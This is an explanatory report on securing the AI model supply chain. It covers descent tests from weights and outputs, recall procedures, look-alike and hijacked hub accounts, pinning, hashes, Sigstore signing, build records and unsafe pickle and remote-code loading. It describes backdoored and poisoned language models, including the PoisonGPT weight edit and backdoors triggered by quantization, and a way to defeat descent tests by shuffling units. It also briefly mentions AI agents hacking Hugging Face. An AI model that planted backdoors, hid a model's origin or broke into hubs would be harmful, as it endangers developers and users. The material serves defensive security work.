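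When a model's card names its parent, the name is easy to find. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models with known parents, using their cards without the tags. The first model name in the card's text was the right parent in 54.2% of cases. A program trained on the wider graph of models ranked the right parent first in 44.2%.

In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of people who publish models and 45.3% of those who use them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage. To verify a base model, both groups relied on its metadata and its publisher's reputation rather than technical inspection.

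None of these studies measures how often a tag is present but false. Publishers do sometimes misdescribe a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. An attacker would have more reason than most publishers to leave out the parent model.

### Testing for descent from the weights

Researchers can test for descent without trusting the publisher. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that different teams trained from scratch have unrelated weights even if they do the same job. A fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. The simplest test lines up the weights of two models as long lists x and y and computes their cosine similarity,

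cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

which is close to 1 for near-identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of the language model Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. Against an unrelated model of the same shape, the copy scored 0.003.

The tool modelDNA samples the weights at fixed positions, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes. It combines cosine similarity with three other comparisons and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. In a test on real models with documented parents, it picked the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated ones. These samples are small, so the true error rates could be well above zero. If the comparisons were independent, the results would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 3%, or with missing one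 derived model in five.

The same samples can show what went into a merge. If y is the merged model and x₀, x₁, … are its possible parents, then

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + …, where the shares α add up to 1.

The parents are often fine-tunes of one base model and so nearly identical, which makes an ordinary fit unreliable. But since the shares add up to 1, x₀ can be subtracted from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

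The right side then contains only what each fine-tune changed, and those changes differ enough to tell apart. The maker of Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated them at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method works only if the tester includes the true parents among the candidates.

Comparing weights directly becomes less reliable the more people change a model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), weight similarity dropped clearly for some heavily fine-tuned models and almost vanished after pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers built it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

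Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, devised a test with a known rate of false alarms. A network's layers contain hidden units, whose order makes no difference to the output and is random to begin with. The tester shuffles the units of one model T times and measures how similar each shuffled version is to the second model. If the two models are unrelated, the unshuffled version is no more likely than any other to be the most similar. The probability of a match this good by chance is

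p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as similar) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and an unrelated pair of models gets it once in a hundred tries. A faster version of the test can reach far smaller values. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models of one design, or 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as its ancestor Llama 2 was trained on.

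Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that starts by matching up the units of the two models. It also separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. However, it lacks the first test's guarantee about false alarms.

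### Testing for descent from the outputs

If a model runs on someone else's servers, the tester can't see its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare answers. They send T random pieces of text to the suspected parent f and the model g, and count how often both choose the same next token:

μ = (1/T) × (number of texts on which f and g agree)

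Unrelated language models also agree fairly often, so the researchers measure how often g agrees with a set of control models that cannot be its ancestors. They report that g descends from f only if f agrees with g significantly more often than every control does, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

On two collections that together held over 600 models, the test used 3,000 texts per model and found 80 to 90% of the real parent-child pairs. Of the pairs it reported, 90 to 95% were real. Longer tests found more of the real pairs but also more false ones, because they also picked up models that were merely similar. The results depend heavily on the choice of controls, and with only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the reported pairs in the more varied collection were real.

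These figures are for the harder task, where the tester doesn't know which parent to suspect. When Nikolić and colleagues named the parent in advance, the test found about as many pairs as before, and almost every pair it reported was real. Defenders have this easier task after an incident because they know which model was compromised. The test would still miss 10% to 20% of descendants. The models tested were also fairly small, with at most 4 billion weights, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

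*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a shortlist of a model's possible relatives and controls the error rate for the whole list. In one experiment with 50 candidates, including two true relatives, the shortlist averaged 2.1 models and included the true relatives 96% of the time. If the list is used for a recall, including a few unrelated models is better than missing a relative.

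Weight tests cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may pick up some of the old one's behaviour, but it inherits no weights, and Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent. Only a record of the training data would show the connection.

### Recalling a compromised model

To recall a model, a company first establishes which revision is affected and what is wrong with it. If the package contained code that runs on loading, every machine that loaded it may be compromised, and the company should isolate those machines and replace any passwords and keys the code could have reached. If the fault is in the weights or the chat template, the machines may be fine, but the company has to stop using the model's answers. In either case, it should block new downloads, take the model out of service, and keep one copy in isolated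 storage for investigators.

Different parts of the list then help to find the different forms that the model may have taken.

| Form | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Search for the file hashes, whatever the files are called | Quarantine them |
| Cached downloads | Search servers, laptops and container images | Delete them and rebuild the images |
| Quantized copies and other conversions | Follow the lineage, because their hashes differ | Withdraw them and convert a clean original |
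| Fine-tuned models | Follow the lineage, then run descent tests on models with no recorded parent | Suspend them and retrain from a clean parent |
| Adapters trained on the model | Follow the lineage | Retrain them on a clean base |
| Merges | Follow the lineage or estimate the shares | Merge again without the compromised parent |
| Distilled models | Search the training-data records | Suspend them and retrain without the compromised model's answers |

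A list of models in use can easily miss cached copies. Hugging Face's software stores downloaded models on each machine, and a program may keep loading a model from there long after it was deleted from the hub.

What a descendant inherits depends on where the attack was placed in the original model. Fine-tuning software normally writes a new weights file, so malicious code in the old file isn't carried over, but a chat template or Python file from the package may be. A backdoor in the weights can survive fine-tuning, so until someone has tested the descendant, it is safest to assume the backdoor is still there.

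The company should also trace the fault backward, since the compromised model may not be where it began. Smith and Ingram (2025) cite research in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* in which quantization itself activates harmful behaviour that an attacker has prepared in the full-size model. The original may therefore seem fine while its 4-bit copy misbehaves. Alternatively, whoever converted the model may have tampered with it. If the fault came from an adapter kept as a separate file, removing the adapter restores the base model. If someone has already merged the adapter into the weights, the company has to go back to a stored copy of the base model.

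Nikolić and colleagues list three remedies for a model that descends from a bad one: revoking it, retraining it or fortifying it. Revoking is the quickest. Retraining costs more and is possible only if the company has kept the data and settings, which is why the retailer's entry includes them. Fortifying means leaving the model in place and adding protection, which is hard to justify while nobody knows what triggers the fault.

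The retailer can use the parent field to trace the flagged classifier to support-sentiment, and from there to the 8-bit copy in the phone app. The data team can retrain support-sentiment from a clean parent and replace the model on the help-desk server the same week. The phones will take longer, because each one keeps the old copy until its owner installs the update.

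## Checking who published a model and whether it was altered

A list of models helps in an emergency only if its entries are correct. The retailer's entry for its sentiment classifier lists a parent model, an exact revision and a hash for every file, but someone first had to decide that the downloaded files came from their apparent publisher. Most developers decide this by reading a name on a hub, but attackers can imitate a name and sometimes take over the real one.

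### Names

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the publisher's account name and the name of the model, as in `EleutherAI/gpt-j-6b`. Two accounts can't have the same name at the same time, so the first part identifies the publisher if the user reads it carefully and knows which account is the real one.

In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security ran a demonstration it called PoisonGPT. Its engineers took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited the weights to make it output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The edit was hard to detect with a standard benchmark, on which the model's accuracy differed from the original's by only about 0.1%. The engineers uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face from an account named EleuterAI, without the "h". They didn't measure how many people would mistake the account for EleutherAI's.

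An attacker can use a publisher's real name instead of a misspelling if that name is available. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2025 that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then publish models under the old models' names, and programs that load those models by name would download the new owner's files.

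If a publisher deletes its account, programs that download its models under that account name stop working, which may alert their developers. Developers get no such warning if the publisher moves its models to another account before deleting the old one, for instance after another company acquires it. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. But if an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the programs download the attacker's model.

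Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts, and Google had marked some of these models as verified for deployment. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their server, and deployed the model from the catalogue. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model. On Google's platform this was a container with limited reach, while on Microsoft's they gained the permissions of the service running the model.

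They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, and vulnerable model names in thousands of open-source projects. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. This protects customers who use Vertex AI's catalogue, but not developers whose own code loads a model by an abandoned name.

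On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a cruder look-alike, a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter posted by an account named Open-OSS, among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied the model card almost word for word and added a Python file that fetched a password-stealing program for Windows. The page showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

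Another campaign began in September. As Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, researchers at Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors. The most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no neural network. If the user allowed the package to run its own Python code, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed any other miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts linked to the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

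The fake models had over 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for qwen2-tiny. Pluto's researchers warned that this isn't the number of infected servers, and other evidence suggests that fewer servers were infected. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

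The account name MENXIANGYU doesn't resemble Alibaba's account name, Qwen. A rule that engineers may download only from a list of approved accounts would have stopped this attack and the Privacy Filter copy. It would also have stopped PoisonGPT if a program had compared the names, since a tired engineer could miss the difference. The rule fails when someone else takes over an approved account, so a company also needs to check the files.

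### Pinning a revision

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, a kind of folder that keeps every earlier version. Each version has a 40-character identifier, which Git computes from the contents and history. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the latest version. If the developer adds an identifier, the program requests that version every time, which developers call pinning.

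Pinning protects against the takeover that Unit 42 demonstrated. The attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old version, so a pinned program stops with an error instead of loading the wrong model. Pinning also keeps out later changes to a package, such as the new chat template in the Mir2k campaign that Düzgün found.

The pin has to be the full identifier, because publishers can later move a readable version label, such as "v1.0", to other files. A pin covers only one repository, so if a package's configuration refers to Python code in a second repository, that code needs its own pin.

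Pinning a version doesn't show that it was genuine. Someone who pinned the first version of qwen2-tiny would have received the same miner every time. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 advises scanning and verifying the repository, then copying it into storage the company controls, so that the company no longer depends on the publisher's account. Unit 42 also recommends searching code for model names in unexpected places, such as default settings and comments, where other developers may copy them.

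### Comparing hashes

Even with a pin, the user relies on the hub to send the files that match the identifier. A cryptographic hash lets the user check the files after they arrive. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives an unrelated hash. Finding a different file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number.

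Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, whatever their names. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, used this to find a malicious file from Düzgün's analysis on a second site. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but on that day Ollama, a service for running models locally, still offered timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen requested only Ollama's list of the model's files and their hashes, without downloading the model, and one hash matched that of the malicious file.

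In that case the hash identified a bad file because a researcher had already examined an identical one. Whether a hash can confirm a good file depends on where the reference hash comes from. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, and comparing it with the hash of the downloaded file will reveal a damaged transfer. But an attacker who uploads a malicious model gets a correct hash for it too, and someone who breaks into the hub may be able to change both the file and its displayed hash. AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

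The reference should therefore come from another source, such as the publisher's own website or the company's record of a copy it has already examined. It also has to stay up to date. Gu and colleagues found a hash in the Caffe Model Zoo that no longer matched its file. The comparison is quick, since hashing a 56-gigabyte model at half a gigabyte per second takes under two minutes.

### Signing a package, step by step

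A digital signature connects a hash to an identity. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. Software computes the signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Nobody without the private key should be able to produce a signature that passes this check.

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one OMS signature covers a whole model package, including its configuration and tokenizer. The signer can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to login accounts.

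Suppose the retailer's data team wants to pass its fine-tuned classifier to the team that builds the phone app. The package has four files. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| `README.md` | 1f6b…c3 |
| `config.json` | 7c1e…09 |
| `model.safetensors` | e4a0…5d |
| `tokenizer.json` | 92d7…b8 |

With Sigstore, signing and checking the package works as follows.

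1. **Hash.** The signing tool computes the hash of each file.
2. **List.** It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest, which is the table above in machine-readable form.
3. **Sign.** A member of the data team logs in with a work account. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that links the account's address to a temporary key. The tool signs the manifest with that key, and the certificate expires after about ten minutes, so the team has no permanent key to guard.
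4. **Log.** Sigstore enters the signature and the identity in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and its design exposes later changes to old entries.
5. **Store.** The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in one extra file. The model's own files stay as they were.
6. **Verify.** The app team gives the tool the package, the signature file, the data team's address and the name of the login provider. The tool checks the certificate, the signature and the log entry, then hashes the four files again and compares the results with the manifest.

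If an attacker changes one character of `config.json`, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also corrects the manifest, the signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker can sign the new manifest, but then the certificate contains the attacker's address instead of the data team's. The remaining option is to break into the data team's account. The log would then contain a signature the team never made, which the team can discover if it watches the log.

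*Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore in general terms as a combination of a login service, certificates, signatures and a log that the verifier consults. A company that doesn't want its internal models in a public log can run a private Sigstore service or use its own certificates. The signing tool also works with hardware devices that hold a private key, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*.

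The check depends on the address in the last step. The Qwen2 attacker could have signed qwen2-tiny from a throwaway email account and the signature would have been valid, so a user who checks only for a valid signature learns almost nothing. The user has to know in advance which identity should have signed the package, and to have learned it from somewhere other than the model's page.

The signature also protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates and wrapper code, which people often change after signing. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but few publishers on open hubs do this.

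### What a signature is worth

A valid signature shows who vouches for a file and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the model is harmless. Gu and colleagues could have signed their backdoored traffic-sign network, and it would have passed every signature check. An honest developer can also sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data.

*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for signing models. It argues that open models carry serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited, and proposes using Sigstore to make the supply chain more transparent. In their slides, Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt a standard diagram of threats to open-source software by replacing the build step with model training. The adapted diagram shows that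 an attacker can tamper with the source material, a dependency or the training process, upload a modified model, or break into the hub.

A maker's signature protects well against the last two threats. If the maker signs the model as soon as training ends, nobody can replace it on the hub without invalidating the signature. The signature does not prevent the earlier threats, because they take effect before there is a model to sign.

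Signing also makes it possible to hold signers responsible. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as a claim by an identity. Each user decides which identities to believe on which subjects, and can trust an identity less after it makes a false claim. This works for a company with a reputation to lose, but works badly against attackers who open a new account whenever they lose one, as the Qwen2 attacker did. Users therefore need to start from a short list of signers they trust, because blocking signers after they have cheated is too late.

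One objection to signatures is that models change hands too often to be re-signed each time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each fine-tune needs a new signature and that some systems combine models, adapters and prompt templates from several organisations at runtime. A base model with ten adapters that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible combinations. Signing each part separately takes only eleven signatures, but these don't cover any particular combination.

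The eleven signatures are still useful, even though that objection is right about combinations. If an adapter turns out to leak secrets, as the one Haryati and Zychlinski trained did, investigators can use its signature to identify who published it. The chain of signatures often breaks where a third party converts the model, which is a more serious problem.

### Records of how a model was made

A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was produced, written by the system that produced it. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels for such records in ordinary software. Level 1 requires a record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to write and sign the record, which makes it hard for a developer to forge one. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing key.

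For a training run, the record would contain hashes of the base model, the datasets and the finished weights, along with the exact version of the training code, the settings and the software used. Much of this also belongs in an AI bill of materials, but here the training platform writes the record during the run and signs it, so a user doesn't have to rely on what the team later remembers or chooses to disclose.

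Outsiders can often check the record for ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing the result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that over 96% of the packages in one release of the Linux system Debian come out identical when rebuilt under varied conditions. Three things make this check much harder for model training.

Random variation is the most awkward obstacle to checking a model by repeating its training. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order may vary between runs. The differences are tiny at first but grow during training. An outsider who repeats the run may therefore get different weights and be unable to tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference. Engineers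 can force a fixed order, but this slows training and may not give the same result on other hardware.

Few users could afford to check a large model by retraining it. Meta reported using about 1.7 million processor-hours to train the largest Llama 2 model. Many developers also keep their training data secret, but they can still publish its hash, which commits them to one dataset without revealing it. An auditor with access to the data could later confirm that they match the hash. The hash doesn't show whether the data contain poison, but if someone later finds poison in a known dataset, the published hashes identify the models trained on it.

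Users have to trust the platform that signs a training record. Special hardware can strengthen that trust by signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs. However, the signed statement wouldn't reveal a backdoor that entered through the data listed in the record.

### Rebuilding a quantized copy

Quantization takes far less computing than training and usually needs no secret data, so it should be easier to check. It also creates the widest gap between the models that are signed and the models people use, because the maker signs the full-size weights but many people run a smaller GGUF copy made by someone else.

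The converter could sign the copy too. But as Liu and Tsai argue, a converter who added a backdoor could sign the result just as validly. To show that the copy is faithful to the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. They write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized file and T the conversion. W is the full-size weights and θ the recipe, including how many bits each part gets. C is a set of calibration statistics that show which weights matter most, M is everything that isn't weights, such as the chat template, and E is the computing environment.

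In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained a usable file. The source weights and any calibration statistics were available for 148 of them. None recorded the full environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it, so a third party could not verify any of the 198 by the strictest standard.

Rebuilding a file can still be possible when its score is zero. Liu and Tsai tried it on eight quantized files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. The information on the model cards wasn't enough to reproduce any of the common 4-bit files. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five on ARM processors. The method failed for an older release of the conversion software.

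The two missing details were the exact recipe for each part of the model and a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. That difference can change the scale that a block of weights shares, and so the stored bytes. With one choice of setting, all the platforms they tested produced identical files, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.06%. llama.cpp, the program commonly used to make GGUF files, doesn't use that choice by default.

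Without an exact match, the verifier has to judge whether a difference comes from tampering. Liu and Tsai's statistical test could miss random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and more if the verifier had to allow for a wider range of environments. The test also failed to detect a targeted change to the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers.

When rebuilding does give exact results, a verifier can save work by checking only a sample. If an attacker changed m of N blocks, a random sample of k blocks misses all of them with a probability of about

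(1 − m/N)ᵏ

If 1,000 of a million blocks were altered, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95% probability of including at least one altered block. If the attacker altered only 100, the verifier needs to sample about 30,000 for the same probability, so sampling is a poor defence against a small, precise change.

Even a perfect rebuild shows only that the converter followed the declared steps. If the full-size model contains a backdoor, or an attacker prepared it to misbehave after quantization, an honest conversion still produces a harmful model.

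### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer signed models. A badge on a model's page shows that a signature exists, and users can check it with the open-source OMS tool and Nvidia's public certificate. The instructions fetch that certificate from an NGC server, so a cautious user would keep a trusted copy instead of downloading a new one with each model. HiddenLayer lists Google's Kaggle as another adopter of OMS. IBM began signing its Granite models in October 2025, starting with version 4.0, and includes the signature file in the package.

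Far fewer systems check signatures than could. Nvidia's software for running models, NIM, automatically compares checksums (hashes used to detect changed files), but Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* leaves checking the signature to the user as a separate step. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that, on servers generally, publishers had started to sign models but enforcement at download was still manual. Nguyen and colleagues found no signature checks in common loading code, so most signatures are probably never checked.

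Some tools can make signature checks compulsory. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, can refuse to start a program that breaks a rule. One Sigstore add-on, which Red Hat includes in a commercial product, uses this feature to verify a model's OMS signature before the program starts. The add-on checks only programs that an administrator has labelled. Other common Kubernetes tools verify the container image and may miss a model that the program downloads after it starts.

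If a publisher hasn't signed a model, a company can examine the model, sign the package itself, and let its servers load only packages with that signature. The signature records that the company's reviewers approved those exact files. It doesn't establish who made the model, but requiring it stops engineers from deploying models that haven't been reviewed.

### What officials ask for

Government guidance recommends these checks. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises organisations to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each part of an AI system came from and that it is intact. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and others gave similar advice for training data. The US standards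 agency NIST recommends in SP 800-218A (2024) that developers verify the integrity, provenance and security of an existing model before using it. This guidance is voluntary, but a customer or government buyer can write it into a contract.

The EU's AI Act is binding but less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect attacks on training data and pretrained components. It doesn't prescribe signatures or build records, so providers must choose measures that fit the risk and be able to justify their choice. The duty also extends beyond provenance, because a model from a known maker with valid signatures may still contain a backdoor.

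## Loading a model file without running an attacker's code

With some file formats, opening a model package is enough for a load-time attack, even if a company has checked the package's publisher, revision and hashes. Engineers can avoid much of this risk by choosing a format that stores only numbers. But many models are still available only in older formats, and code can also get in through other files in the package.

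### How pickle rebuilds a model

A Python program holds a model in memory as an object, which may contain the weights, the network's design and the training settings. Pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects, writes a file of instructions for rebuilding the object. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter carries out the instructions in order.

Most of the instructions do routine work, such as creating an empty list or reading in a number. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the ones that matter for security into imports, invocations and alterations. An import fetches a function by name from the Python libraries on the machine, an invocation calls it, and an alteration changes an object that already exists.

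Ordinary PyTorch files also need to import and call functions. To restore a weight matrix, the interpreter imports PyTorch's function for rebuilding matrices and calls it with the matrix's shape and the position of its numbers in the file. A malicious file can use the same mechanism to import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with the attacker's command, because pickle has no rule that distinguishes the two cases. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

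Security researchers have warned since 2011 that loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Developers kept using pickle because it can save almost any Python object. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) points out that safetensors, the main alternative for PyTorch models, can't store a network's design or the state of an unfinished training run.

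In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Qin and colleagues found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures suggest that publishers are giving up pickle, but the second covers only new repositories, so it doesn't show that the old files have gone. The most popular new pickle model still had 7.2 million downloads a month. Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an added pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released all three models in safetensors.

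### Code in other parts of the package

Some packages include Python code for unusual network designs, and that code should run only if the user allows it. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models, the `trust_remote_code` setting controls this.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 1.7% of Hugging Face repositories (36,697 of 2,107,935). The share was 4.6% on ModelScope, and all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub needed custom code. Most of this code is probably legitimate. For example, DeepSeek-R1's package includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

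Someone has to read the code to be sure it is safe, and automatic tools don't help much. Siddiq and colleagues ran four security scanners on the repositories they had collected, and none reported a problem in the code that can run during loading. But these scanners mainly examine model files, so this is weak evidence that the Python code is safe. Bandit, a tool for finding weaknesses in Python programs, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which are common and mostly harmless. The researchers also found that only 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files they collected could run during loading, so a reviewer can begin with about half of the files.

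Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should keep all such code from running, but in 2026 researchers found several ways around it. On 4 June, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker run code through the standard loading command, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The flaw was in how the library read `config.json`. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity institute, the attacker named another repository in the `_attn_implementation_internal` field. The library downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it, even if the weights were in safetensors.

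OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. Sources differ on which versions had the flaw. INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0, while Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, lists 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Updating to 5.3.0 or later is the right response in either case.

On 27 July the security company Zafran published details of three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces all three to the same mistake in the library, which checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another.

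| Flaw | Severity | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | A formatting error made the library load a file called `None.py`, which the check overlooked |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The publisher could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the download of the code |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | Three more variants, one of which skipped the check for models loaded from a local folder |

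Any single download is unlikely to fall within the 0.3 seconds, but a popular model is downloaded so often that some would. Pinning a revision should prevent this, since both requests then fetch the same version. The local-folder variant is more troubling because it can affect careful users, who often download a package and inspect it before loading it from disk.

Hugging Face fixed all three in Diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May, almost three months before Zafran published. Companies that still run older container images may not have the fix. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Mascellino says Hugging Face has acknowledged.

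### What each format can run

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorted fifteen model formats by whether an attacker can put code in them. It rated pickle and its variants as vulnerable, the TensorFlow and Keras formats as partly vulnerable, and safetensors and GGUF as not known to be vulnerable.

| Format | What can run on loading | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based PyTorch (`.pt`, `.pth`, many `.bin`) | Any Python function on the machine, unless the loader restricts it | The code, the network's design and the weights |
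| Keras (`.h5`, `.keras`) | Python code in a Lambda layer, a part of the network that holds a custom function | The weights, and any script the publisher supplies for loading the model |
| safetensors | Nothing from the file | The weights, and every other file in the package |
| GGUF | Nothing from the file by design | The weights, the chat template, and any data hidden in the file |

Casey and colleagues found that, for Keras versions after 2.13, the program loading the model must itself define the custom function. An attacker can get round this by supplying a loading script with the model.

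A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a JSON header, which lists each matrix's name, shape and position. The rest of the file is numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so it is safe to open, and it has been through independent security audits. A bug in the software that reads the file could still make opening it unsafe, as with a photograph or a PDF.

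### Malicious models on the hubs

In February 2024, JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them, from an account called baller423, opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

Zhao and colleagues then ran a detection system called MalHug for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts suspicious code from model files and follows the data through it, looking for combinations such as reading system information and then sending it over the internet. Among 705,991 models, it found 91 malicious ones, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle or a variant and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

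Some of the 91 were researchers' harmless demonstrations, but these aren't always easy to tell from real attacks. An account called star23 published ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them, but the models opened working reverse shells to servers in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland.

MalHug also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets. Hugging Face's software ran such scripts by default at the time, so someone who downloaded only training data could be attacked.

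Casey and colleagues used the riskier method of loading 12,973 models inside isolated containers and recording what the computer did, watching for behavior such as new network connections and programs starting. Their tool flagged 86 files, 14 of which were malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a reverse shell, and the others did things like open a web browser or print a message. The true number of malicious files may be higher. When Kellas and colleagues later tested the tool on 84 known malicious files, it missed 40, partly because it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

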